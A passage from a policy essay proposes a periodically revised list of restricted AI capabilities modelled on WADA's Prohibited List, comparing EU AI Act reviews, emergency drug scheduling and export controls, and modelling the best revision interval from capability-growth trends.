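WADA can keep to this timetable partly because the principles are in a separate document, the Code. Work on the 2027 Code began in May 2023, according to Global Sports Advocates' *Timeline for Updating the World Anti-Doping Code*, and included a round of comments on key concepts before drafting began. The process takes more than three and a half years from the start of work to the date the new Code takes effect. If every change to the List had to wait for a change to the Code, most of the drugs would be old by the time WADA banned them.

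### How governments adopt the List

Sports bodies accept each edition automatically, but governments have obligations under two treaties, the UNESCO convention and the Council of Europe's Anti-Doping Convention of 1989. The Council of Europe convention has the Prohibited List as an appendix, and a Monitoring Group representing the governments must approve each new version. The group approved the 2025 List by written procedure on 18 December 2024, two weeks before the List took effect (Council of Europe, *The 2025 Prohibited List*, 2024).

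By December the vote is mostly a formality, because governments have already had the chance to comment on the draft. But it means that no government is bound by a text that an outside body can rewrite on its own, and it takes little effort because nobody has to call a meeting. The treaty's copy of the List states that WADA maintains the official text and that the English version prevails over the French, so a copying error shouldn't create a second, competing list.

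An AI list could work the same way if several governments agreed to share one. An expert body would maintain the text, and each government would adopt every edition as an annex to its own law or to a treaty. If a government adopted an edition late or objected to it, developers would face two editions at once. WADA's arrangement has the same weakness, with only two weeks between the governments' approval and the start date in 2024.

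### How the European Union revises its lists

The EU's AI Act also separates what changes often from what changes rarely, but it puts the bans in the part that is harder to change. The prohibited practices are in Article 5, in the body of the Act, so only new legislation can add or remove any. The high-risk uses are in an annex, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend itself through a delegated act. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block such an act.

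The Commission can add a use to the annex only if it falls within one of eight existing areas, such as employment or law enforcement, and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. To delete a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a high risk and that deleting it would not reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission reviews the need for new areas much less often, first by 2 August 2028 and then every four years, under the review clause reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 112*.

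The same clause tells the Commission to assess both lists once a year. It published its first assessment, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. The Commission drew on three sources:

- **Member states.** Most of the national representatives who took part saw no need to change the bans, largely because they had so little experience of applying them.
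- **A public consultation.** It ran for six weeks in June and July 2025 and drew 547 responses, of which 150 were from companies and seven from universities. Slightly more than 10% proposed new bans and about 20% proposed additions to the high-risk list.
- **Incident records.** The Commission sorted through 3,791 incidents that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had collected from public sources such as news reports between January 2024 and May 2025.

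The consultation is weaker evidence than you might expect from the number of responses. The Commission reported that a significant number of respondents thought the existing bans were sufficient, but it counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the bans.

The incidents were more useful. About 30% seemed relevant enough to examine closely, and they exposed a gap in Article 5, which did not cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The nearest existing bans covered systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, but the Commission concluded that they didn't apply, because the images don't manipulate the victims into doing anything.

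The Commission chose to wait on nearly everything else. It marked a long list of items for monitoring, including therapy chatbots, AI-assisted scams and political disinformation. One member state had suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover the risk, but it marked the issue for monitoring as well. It did not commit to deciding on any of these items by a particular date.

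The review's main flaw was its timing. WADA publishes its List two months after consultation closes, but the Commission took ten months. The review's incident records ended on 31 May 2025 and were almost a year old when it came out. By then, AI models had for the first time completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Anterola and colleagues propose as a common threshold. More recent incident records would probably not have shown this, because it happened in tests, and the Commission's method did not include capability tests.

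Meanwhile, the supposedly slower procedure produced new bans. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its deadlines. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the final version also banned the two kinds of image generation in which the Commission had found a gap. It was signed on 8 July 2026, seven weeks after the review, and the new bans apply from 2 December 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*).

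The review probably didn't prompt the bans, since Parliament and the Council were already negotiating the bill when the review appeared. They also had a reason to hurry, because without the bill many of the duties for high-risk systems would have begun on 2 August. The bill became law just over eight months after it was proposed, which is fast for EU legislation. But the next gap in Article 5 may turn up when no urgent bill is under negotiation.

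The bill also made the next few reviews harder. The Commission and the member states both said they needed practical experience before they could judge the high-risk list, but the bill postponed the duties for systems on that list to 2 December 2027. The assessments due in 2026 and 2027 will therefore have almost no experience to draw on. They could still be useful if the Commission looked at evidence that doesn't depend on the rules being in force, such as test results and trials.

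### A calendar for an AI list

An AI issuer could follow WADA's steps in the same order but shorten most of them. This calendar runs for 26 weeks, from the day the issuer stops collecting evidence to the day the new edition takes effect, so the issuer could run it once or twice a year.

| Week | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The issuer closes its file of test results, incidents, monitoring reports and outside proposals |
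| 1–3 | A drafting group meets, has disputed tests rerun, and publishes a draft with reasons for each change |
| 4–9 | Anyone may comment |
| 10–11 | The drafting group meets again, tests models released since week 0, and publishes answers to the main objections |
| 12–13 | A separate review committee examines the draft and may alter it |
| 14 | The issuer's board approves the edition and publishes it |
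| 26 | The edition takes effect |

The European consultation suggests that six weeks is long enough to get a good response. WADA allows three months, but many of the bodies it consults have to ask their own members first. Large AI companies have full-time policy staff and could reply sooner. A short consultation would be hardest on academics and small developers, so the issuer should set the dates a year ahead.

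A comment period much shorter than six weeks would be risky. In July 2026 WADA gave stakeholders only 20 days to comment on new rules for testing at major events, according to Xinhua's *WADA proposes anti-doping rule changes for host nations at major events* (2026). That may be enough for a rule that assigns responsibilities, but a developer that wants to dispute a capability threshold needs time to run the test on its own models first.

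Evidence that arrives after week 0 should be grounds for correcting or removing a proposed entry, but not for adding a new one, because nobody would have had a chance to comment on it. New dangers would wait for the next edition or, if urgent, go through an emergency revision. Weeks 10 and 11 include retesting because a company can release a new model within three months, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6.

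Controlled trials take months, so they don't fit into the three weeks of drafting. The calendar works only if the issuer monitors abilities and pays for studies all year, then uses the drafting weeks to judge results it already has. An issuer with no monitoring programme would end up collecting opinions and news reports once a year, as the Commission does.

The issuer should publish each scheduled edition even if the list hasn't changed, along with the proposals it rejected. Otherwise developers can't tell whether the issuer considered a borderline capability and decided not to list it, or never considered it.

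The drafting group would need a different mix of people from WADA's, with evaluators who design and run capability tests in place of laboratory analysts. It would also need experts in the fields where harm would happen, such as virologists or network defenders, because a high test score may mean little in practice. Statisticians would be useful for thresholds that depend on a handful of attempts. The group should also include someone from a small company without a legal department to point out when the text is impossible to follow, as athletes do for WADA.

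### Using developers' knowledge without giving them the decision

Most of the people who know the strongest models best work for the companies that an AI list would restrict. This conflict of interest is a smaller problem for WADA. Drug companies give it information about their products, but sport is a small part of their market, so a listing rarely costs them much.

WADA dealt with a similar conflict of interest in 2026. When a country hosts the Olympics, its national anti-doping organisation knows the venues, the local police and the laboratories, but it has an interest in its country's athletes doing well. The Executive Committee decided unanimously that from January 2027 a host's agency will not help plan the tests at the Olympic and Paralympic Games or choose which athletes to test. Its staff will not test their own country's athletes unless there is no practicable alternative. WADA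 expects host agencies to keep helping with intelligence, logistics and local knowledge.

The United States, which will host the 2028 Games in Los Angeles, objected that the rule would raise costs and cause logistical problems. WADA's July proposal had also covered world championships in Olympic sports. After hearing concerns about cost during the consultation, WADA let international federations decide whether to apply the rule at their own events.

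The issuer of an AI list could divide the work the same way. Employees of AI developers would submit evidence, answer the drafting group's questions and comment on drafts, but they would not sit on the drafting group, the review committee or the board. The issuer would publish their submissions, except for details that could help an attacker.

Barring current employees would not be enough, because AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares, and somebody who left two years ago may still own a lot of them. Members who hold such shares should sell them or stay out of the decision. This has to apply to shares in any developer, including developers whose models the entry doesn't restrict. If only one company's model has reached a threshold, a strict entry hurts that company and helps its competitors, so a member with shares in a competitor also has a stake in the outcome.

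A very strict conflict-of-interest rule would exclude most of the people who understand the subject, so the rule could be strict for one committee and more lenient for the other. The drafting group could accept former employees who had been out of the industry for, say, a year and had sold their shares. The review committee could refuse anyone who had taken money from a developer in the previous five years. This would limit the damage a biased drafter could do, because reviewers without recent ties to the industry could change the draft. The five-year rule would leave the review committee with less technical knowledge, so it would need its own budget to commission tests.

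Independent testers raise a similar problem, because many depend on developers for access to models or for payment. Laboratories that test athletes would be in the same position if the athletes hired them. The issuer should pay for the tests it relies on and legally require developers to give testers access to their models, so that a developer can't cut off a tester whose results it dislikes.

A few fields may have no qualified expert without a conflict of interest. Nuclear weapons are a likely example, since much of the relevant knowledge is classified. WADA's exception for cases where its conflict-of-interest rule isn't practicable is a sensible precedent, but such an exception would be easy to abuse. The issuer should name each person it admits this way, publish the reason, and let that person advise but not vote.

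## Choosing how often to revise

An issuer that follows the 26-week calendar can publish once or twice a year, or more often if it lets editions overlap. Publishing more often shortens the time a new danger stays off the list, but it gives the issuer more work and developers more rules to keep up with. The first thing to estimate is how long a known danger stays off the list under a fixed schedule.

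### The delay that a schedule causes

Let the lead time L be the time from the day the issuer stops accepting evidence to the day the edition takes effect, and let T be the time between editions. Evidence that arrives just before the cut-off waits L months. Evidence that arrives just after it misses that edition and waits L + T months. If evidence is equally likely to arrive on any day:

average delay = L + T/2

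WADA's experts finish their draft at the end of April and the List takes effect on 1 January, so the delay L is 8 months. WADA revises the List every year, so the interval T between revisions is 12 months.

| Schedule | Lead time (months) | Interval (months) | Range of delay (months) | Average delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADA's annual List | 8 | 12 | 8 to 20 | 14 |
| The 26-week calendar, once a year | 6 | 12 | 6 to 18 | 12 |
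| The 26-week calendar, twice a year | 6 | 6 | 6 to 12 | 9 |
| A quarterly list with a one-month cut-off and one month's notice | 2 | 3 | 2 to 5 | 3.5 |

These figures assume that the issuer acts at the first opportunity. WADA took at least six years to act on tramadol, and its calendar can account for no more than 20 months of that.

Publishing more often can't bring the average delay below the lead time. A monthly list on the 26-week calendar would still have an average delay of 6.5 months. The quarterly list in the table has a shorter delay only because it skips most of the consultation and notice. It leaves one month in total for drafting, comments, review and approval, which is too short for a developer to rerun a disputed test.

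### What AI models gain during the delay

A banned drug does not get stronger over those 14 months, but AI models keep improving. The best-known measure of how fast they improve comes from METR, which times software engineers and other specialists on a set of tasks, then fits a curve to each AI model's results on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length measures how difficult a task is, and that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

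The latest figure comes from METR's November 2026 update. The strongest models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who credits The Information for the numbers. The growth during a delay is then:

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Over WADA's average delay of 14 months, the length of the tasks models can manage would grow about 15-fold. Over the quarterly list's 3.5 months, it would roughly double. With a slightly longer doubling time of 4 months, it would grow about 11-fold over 14 months and 1.8-fold over 3.5 months. With the 14-month delay, a developer could therefore test a model against an entry written for models that managed tasks a tenth as long.

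The doubling time seems fairly reliable, although it depends on the period measured. METR (2026) reported in January that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record but every 130.8 days since 2023. Even at the slower rate, the horizon would become about 4.5 times as long in 14 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in METR's figures for how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the same margin applies to the 3.6-month figure, the horizon would become 12 to 20 times as long in 14 months.

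The length of an individual model's time horizon is much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly regularly with task length, so this matters more for the history of the trend than for today's models.

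A more serious problem is that the tasks differ from real work in being self-contained and having answers that a computer can mostly check. METR's update added some tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation, but its staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at tasks that require judgement too, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5, but METR has too few such tasks to establish a trend. Epoch AI, a research institute, also found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily check answers and so train models on them.

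Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to make a stronger version of this objection. At an 80% success rate, the companies' models could handle real internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times higher for OpenAI and 41 times higher for Google, and Naam found that the gap was growing. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less, so its results may differ.

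The right rate for a restricted capability list depends on the entry. For hacking, the issuer should plan for the fast rate, because an attacker finds out at once whether a break-in worked and companies can train models on tasks like that. Breaking into a real company's network is messier than a test, so 3.6 months is a cautious assumption. Manipulation involves far more judgement, and nobody has a good estimate of how fast that ability is growing. The issuer can cover both in one list by retesting abilities like hacking for every edition and slower-growing ones for every second or third.

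### Faster research and slow forecasts

The doubling time could shorten if AI takes over more of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how the company did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a six-level scale from no involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

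The rise doesn't mean that research became 26 times more automated in six months. If many tasks were just short of "AI-led" in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all into that category at once. Claude also rated its own contribution, and its ratings may be biased. For an issuer, the speed of research is a more useful measure. Anthropic's August risk report described research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November a heavily redacted METR study found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Anthropic's own threshold for AI research is set at a doubling, so a model may have gone from below a threshold to around it within three months, while a revision on WADA's calendar would have taken at least eight.

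Forecasters have also struggled to keep up. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the best 50% time horizon that models would have on software tasks at the end of the year. The best measured model then managed about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20, but she raised her median to 24 because progress might have sped up, and put her 80th percentile at about 40. By early March METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecasts much too conservative. By November models had reached a working week, or about 40 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is loose, but that is close to her 80th percentile with a month of the year left.

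Naam's data suggest that forecasts of real work have erred in the other direction. An issuer therefore shouldn't fix its revision interval for ten years based on any forecast. It could set a maximum interval in its rules and recalculate the best interval each year from its monitoring data.

### The interval that costs least

That calculation needs three inputs. K is the full cost of one revision, including the time that developers spend reading it and changing their tests. r is the number of new dangers that appear per month, and h is the harm that each one does for every month that the list doesn't cover it. Ignoring the lead time for now, the average danger waits T/2 months for the next edition, so:

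cost per month = K/T + rhT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −K/T² + rh/2, is zero, which gives:

best T = √(2K/(rh))

If K is 40 and rh is 5, in any shared unit, the best T is √16, or 4 months. The table shows the cost per month for this and other intervals.

| Interval | Cost of revisions | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3 | 30 | 33.3 |
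| 6 months | 6.7 | 15 | 21.7 |
| 4 months | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 months | 13.3 | 7.5 | 20.8 |

The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI, but the result isn't very sensitive to them. Because the best interval varies with the square root of K, an issuer that was wrong about K by a factor of four would choose an interval twice or half as long as the best one, which would raise the total cost by 25%. Larger differences do matter. With K at 400, the best interval would be 12.6 months, close to WADA's. WADA's situation may be roughly like this, since it has to inform athletes and doctors almost everywhere in the world, and a new stimulant does limited harm in a year.

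The lead time adds a cost of rh × L per month, which doesn't affect the best T but can be the largest part of the total. With an rh of 5, WADA's eight-month lead time would add 40 a month, more than the revisions and the waiting between editions combined. Revising every 4 months instead of every 12 would lower the total by 13.3 a month, while keeping the annual edition and cutting the lead time to two months would lower it by 30. An issuer that wants to respond faster should therefore consider shortening its lead time first, even though most of that time is for comment and notice.

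An emergency route also lengthens the best interval between scheduled revisions. If it catches three quarters of new dangers, only a quarter wait for the schedule, so rh falls to 1.25 and the best interval doubles to 8 months. The total in the table would fall from 20 to 10 a month, not counting the emergency revisions themselves. The gain would be larger if the route caught the worst dangers, because h would be lower for the rest.

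### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that an unlisted danger does the same harm every month, but the harm may grow as later models get better at the same dangerous task or more people learn to use them for it. If the monthly harm doubled every 3.6 months from the first evidence, and the lead time were two months, the best interval would fall from 4 months to about 2.75. It would not fall further because each revision still costs 40.

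Fatigue, by contrast, favors less frequent revision. A compliance officer who would read one new edition a year carefully may only skim four, and a small developer may give up trying to follow them. If fatigue added another 40 to the cost of each revision, the best interval would rise from 4 months to 5.7. Frequent editions would also overlap. With a 26-week process and a four-month interval, developers would be commenting on one draft while preparing to comply with the previous edition. A six-month interval avoids this and, in the example, costs only 8% more than the four-month optimum.

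Lost trust is harder to measure. Every revision is also an opportunity to weaken a rule, and AI companies have done so. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' safety frameworks and found that three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of their revisions omitted or only partly identified 64% of the material changes, and they left out weakenings more often than improvements (70% against 52%). One researcher designed the coding scheme, and AI models did much of the coding, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

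This doesn't show that frequent revision causes weakening. Anthropic had the most versions, nine, but since version 2.2 it has also published a copy of every revision to its main framework with each change marked. Without such a record, readers of a list would have to compare the editions themselves to find out whether a rule had become weaker, and four editions a year would mean four comparisons. How much trust an issuer loses by revising often therefore depends partly on how well it reports its changes, so better reporting makes a shorter interval more practical.

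### Calendar triggers and event triggers

All of this assumes that revisions follow the calendar, but an issuer could instead revise in response to an event, such as a large jump in ability. Anthropic's former rule for reassessing its models combined the two approaches. A new model needed a full assessment if its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods) had risen at least fourfold since the last assessed model, or if six months' worth of improvements to training and tools had accumulated. Anthropic included the six-month condition because it had no good way to measure what those other improvements added. Its later framework relies on the calendar and requires a risk report every three to six months.

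This rule governed model testing, but the same choice arises when revising a list. A fixed interval allows more change between revisions when progress speeds up. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 196.5 days, the best time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.9 in six months. At the current rate, it grows by a factor of about 3.2. An event trigger avoids this by requiring a revision after a set amount of progress, whenever that occurs. For example, a rule to revise whenever the best time horizon has tripled would now require a revision about every 5.7 months, and more often if progress accelerated.

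Someone still has to measure the event that triggers a revision, and this is getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the growing difficulty of measurement as much emphasis as the progress itself. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans more than three doublings. Noise could therefore trigger a tripling rule, or the rule could fail to trigger after a real jump. METR's previous set of tasks was unreliable above 16 hours, and METR warned that its chart was not a complete record of the most capable models. Each measurement typically took at least one to two weeks, and METR had none for some recent models, including GPT-5.5.

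Developers would also influence the result, because they decide which models outsiders can test and when. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access to internal data, to check measurements such as its automation estimate. An issuer would need a similar arrangement at every company whose progress could trigger a revision.

Developers can exploit calendar triggers because they choose when to release their models. The average delay of L + T/2 holds only if new dangers arrive at random. A company that knew the cut-off date could release a model the day after and gain the longest possible delay, which is 20 months under WADA's dates and 12 months under a twice-yearly list. An athlete could do the same with a new drug each May, although catch-all clauses make this risky in sport.

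Scheduled and event-triggered revisions work best together. The calendar should set the latest date for each edition, because developers, commenters and governments need to plan ahead. An event should only bring forward the date on which the issuer stops taking evidence. The remaining steps would keep their normal length, so nobody would lose time to comment or prepare. A danger too urgent for that would go through the emergency route.

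The events that trigger an early revision should be easy to observe and hard to dispute. One good trigger is the strongest models passing nearly every task in the test an entry relies on, because the entry can then no longer distinguish a model just over the limit from a far more dangerous one. Another is a developer's report that a model has reached a threshold for a monitored ability. General measures like the time horizon are too noisy for a tripling to force a revision by itself, but a tripling could require the issuer to publish, within a month, its reasons for revising early or waiting.

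## Revising in an emergency

Some dangers require a revision before the next scheduled edition, even if the issuer brings that edition forward. In a comment in its *World Anti-Doping Code 2021*, which applies until the end of 2026, WADA commits to revising the Prohibited List "on an expedited basis whenever the need arises". WADA deleted that comment from the 2027 Code, but Article 4.1 still requires a new List "as often as necessary", so the agency can still make expedited revisions.

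Urgent changes to the Prohibited List get very little special treatment. WADA must still send them to signatories and governments for comment, and the usual three months' notice applies unless the List or the revision sets another date. Article 4.1 doesn't define an emergency, lower the standard of evidence for urgent changes or set an expiry date for them.

### Seven months to ban xenon

Inhaling xenon, a gas that can be used as an anaesthetic, prompts the body to make more EPO, the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. In February 2014, around the time of the Winter Olympics in Sochi, The Economist and the German broadcaster WDR reported that Russian athletes had been using it, and some reports traced the practice back to the 2004 Athens Games. The Peninsula's *Russia sees ‘nothing wrong’ in athletes inhaling xenon* (2014) quotes Vladimir Uiba, the head of Russia's Federal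 Biomedical Agency, who said athletes might have used it and saw nothing wrong with that because WADA had not banned it.

WADA's experts discussed xenon at their ordinary April meeting and recommended banning it together with argon, another gas they classed as activating the same biological pathway. The Executive Committee agreed in May, and WADA announced the decision on 18 May, according to Canadian Running's *WADA bans xenon gas* (2014). The formal notice went to sports bodies on 30 May, and the ban took effect on 1 September.

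About half of those seven months came after the decision. WADA (2014) explained that the three-month notice period would begin only once UNESCO had told every government in its anti-doping convention about the change, so WADA didn't control when the period started. WADA described the three months as required, even though the Code lets a revision set a different date.

The emergency route banned xenon only four months sooner than the ordinary route would have. The reports had reached WADA before the April draft, so an ordinary revision would have banned the gas on 1 January 2015. Even with the emergency route, athletes could still legally inhale it during the Tour de France in July 2014.

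When WADA banned xenon, it had good evidence that athletes were using the gas but little evidence that it helped them. Olivier Rabin, the agency's science director, told the BBC that WADA had "serious information" about its use in preparing for major events, as road.cc reported. But USADA's *Potentially Dangerous Class Of Substances Added To The 2014 WADA Prohibited List* (2014) acknowledged that no credible study had proved xenon a safe or effective way to enhance performance. Prentice Steffen, the Garmin-Sharp cycling team doctor who led the call for a ban, had looked into xenon for his own riders. He saw no benefit in it for safety or performance, and he objected to it mainly on ethical grounds.

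Better evidence came six months after the ban. In *Subanesthetic xenon increases erythropoietin levels in humans*, Ney, Stoppe and colleagues (2015) had healthy volunteers breathe either 30% xenon or a control gas for an hour. Xenon raised EPO levels, which peaked 24 hours later. This supports the listing, which requires only a potential effect on performance, but the trial didn't measure performance.

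The ban was also hard to enforce. Cyclingnews' *Xenon and Argon added to WADA prohibited list* and Physics Today's *World Anti-Doping Agency bans gases but can’t test for them* (2014) reported that no test existed when the ban began, although USADA had told athletes that testing could detect this class of substance. Ney and colleagues could detect xenon in the first 24 hours after exposure, so a tester would need to arrive within about a day.

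Argon, which makes up nearly 1% of ordinary air, stayed on the List for five years and four months, until WADA removed it from the 2020 edition. WADA's one-sentence explanation in its summary was that after re-evaluation the gas no longer met the criteria, and it did not explain what had changed. WADA had added argon alongside xenon, although the reports from Russia were about xenon, and no deadline required anyone to review argon's listing.

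### Why carbon monoxide took almost eighteen months

Carbon monoxide can increase red blood cell production too, by depriving the body of oxygen. Doctors and researchers also use small doses to measure a person's total haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. *Tour riders are inhaling carbon monoxide to optimise altitude training* (Mc Laughlin, 2024) reported on 12 July 2024 that at least three Tour de France teams had access to a device that delivers precise doses. The teams said they used it only to measure the effects of training at altitude, and Mc Laughlin found no hard evidence that any of them was using the gas to enhance performance.

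The evidence for an effect was stronger for carbon monoxide than it had been for xenon. In one 2020 study, athletes who inhaled carbon monoxide several times a day for three weeks increased their haemoglobin by 4.8% and their maximum oxygen uptake by 2.8%. Carbon monoxide is also far more dangerous than xenon. Inhaling it appeared to conflict with WADA's rules on manipulating blood, but national agencies had told researchers that it was allowed.

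Cycling's world governing body, the Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), acted first. In December 2024 it announced that it would propose a ban on medical grounds, citing the side effects and the fact that nothing was known about long-term harm. According to UCI (2025), its Management Committee approved the ban at a meeting that ended on 1 February 2025, and it took effect nine days later.

The UCI kept the rule narrow and separate from the anti-doping rules. It banned anyone from possessing the breathing equipment with its gas cylinders outside a medical facility. In a medical facility, a rider may inhale the gas once for a measurement and again after two weeks. The UCI also asked WADA to take a position on the gas.

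WADA said in November 2024 that it would look into repeated exposure to carbon monoxide, according to Bolander Lifestyle's *Cycling union bans riders from inhaling carbon monoxide* (2025). The Executive Committee approved the ban on the ordinary schedule in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, almost eighteen months after the first report. Athletes outside cycling had nearly eleven more months before the List named the gas.

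The slower route's one clear advantage was time to word the entry carefully. An entry that simply named carbon monoxide would have covered smokers and anyone who trained beside a busy road. WADA chose the words "non-diagnostic use" to separate doping from smoke, exhaust fumes and medical tests. But USADA had named carbon monoxide among the gases with very serious health risks in 2014, when it announced the xenon ban, so WADA could have prepared a careful entry long before it needed one.

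Having two bodies involved worked better than either would have alone. The UCI quickly made a rule for cycling, where the practice had come to light, and WADA took the time to write an entry covering every sport. The same approach could work for AI, with one national regulator or company adopting a narrow rule within days and the issuer of the shared list adding an entry later.

### Faster powers in other fields

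Drug law is a closer model than sport for emergency revision, because its urgent entries expire. The US Controlled Substances Act lets the Attorney General temporarily place a drug in Schedule I, the strictest category, to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General has delegated this power to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A permanent listing requires the government to weigh eight factors, but a temporary one requires only three: the pattern of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health. The DEA must publish notice of its intention, inform the health department and wait at least 30 days before issuing the order, which lasts two years, or three if a permanent listing is under way.

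The Act bars courts from directly reviewing a temporary order. The Supreme Court upheld the power to issue these orders in *Touby v. United States* (1991), but accepted that a defendant in a criminal case may challenge one.

The 30-day wait can prevent a mistake even without a court ruling. In August 2016 the DEA announced that it would temporarily schedule the active compounds of kratom, a plant that many people took for pain. After protests from users and members of Congress, it withdrew the notice in October.

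Britain's equivalent, a temporary class drug order, can take effect at once. The Home Secretary makes the order after consulting scientific advisers. It lapses unless Parliament approves it within 40 days (not counting long recesses), and lasts a year at most. Having the drug for personal use isn't an offence under such an order, so a ban based on thin evidence mainly exposes dealers to prosecution. The first order, in April 2012, covered methoxetamine, a drug similar to ketamine. The government made the control permanent in February 2013.

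US export controls can be just as fast. The Commerce Department can tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular product, and the requirement takes effect when the letter arrives. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 AI chips to China or Russia. The general rule followed on 7 October. For the six weeks between, the restriction existed only in private letters, and the public knew of it because Nvidia told its investors.

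The lists attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention, called schedules, are among the slower ones to change. On 4 March 2018 attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed. The schedules did not name these agents. The Convention's member states, including Russia, agreed on 27 November 2019 to add them, and the change took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

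That delay had limited effect because the Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not a schedule names it. The Salisbury attack was therefore already illegal. The schedules mostly determine which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection. A good catch-all clause reduces the need for emergency revision.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Time until it binds | Expiry | Review |
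|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADA's List (xenon) | Reports that athletes were using it | Executive Committee, on expert advice | 106 days after the announcement | None | No duty to recheck |
| Cycling's carbon monoxide ban | Danger to riders' health | UCI Management Committee | 9 days after the meeting | None stated | UCI asked WADA for a position |
| US temporary scheduling | Imminent hazard to public safety | Attorney General, through the DEA | At least 30 days after notice | 2 years, plus 1 | Permanent procedure; courts in criminal cases |
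| UK temporary class drug order | Misuse, or likely misuse, with possible harm | Home Secretary, after expert advice | At once | 12 months | Parliament, within 40 days |
| US export letter | Risk that a buyer will put the product to a military or other forbidden use | Commerce Department | On receipt | None | None required |
| Chemical weapons schedules (Novichok) | Proposal by a member state | Member states together | 193 days after adoption | None | None required |

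The fastest powers in the table belong to governments that can punish whoever disobeys. These powers differ most in whether a decision has to be revisited. The two drug laws require a new decision by a fixed date, while an export letter can stay in force indefinitely without anyone having to justify it.

### What AI has so far

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission act quickly against individual models, but it has no fast procedure for changing the list of banned practices in Article 5. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a qualified alert when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. An alert about one provider's model doesn't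 restrict similar models from other providers, and it can't add a practice to Article 5.

That is why the EU needed a new law to ban the two kinds of sexual image generation that Article 5 did not cover. The law, signed in July 2026, set the bans to start 147 days later, which was more notice than WADA gave for xenon. The EU set the same date for everyone, although developers of general image generators need time to build filters, while an app whose only purpose is to undress people in photographs needs very little time to comply.

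Existing channels for reporting AI incidents could supply evidence for an emergency listing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Axios reported that the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, but the two countries have no common list to update in response to a warning.

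AI companies can move faster than any of these bodies, as OpenAI did with Astra, because each controls its own models. But a company's emergency measures don't bind its competitors, and the company can end those measures at any time.

### Deciding whether a danger is urgent

An emergency listing has to pass two tests. The evidence must justify restricting the ability at all, and acting now must be worth more than waiting for the next edition. Let W be the number of months that the emergency route saves, and let q again be the probability that the danger is real. Let h be the harm that the restriction prevents each month if the danger is real, and c its monthly cost if it isn't. Let E be the one-off cost of acting without the usual comment and notice, such as cancelled launches and badly worded entries. Then:

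gain from acting now = W × (q × h − (1 − q) × c) − E

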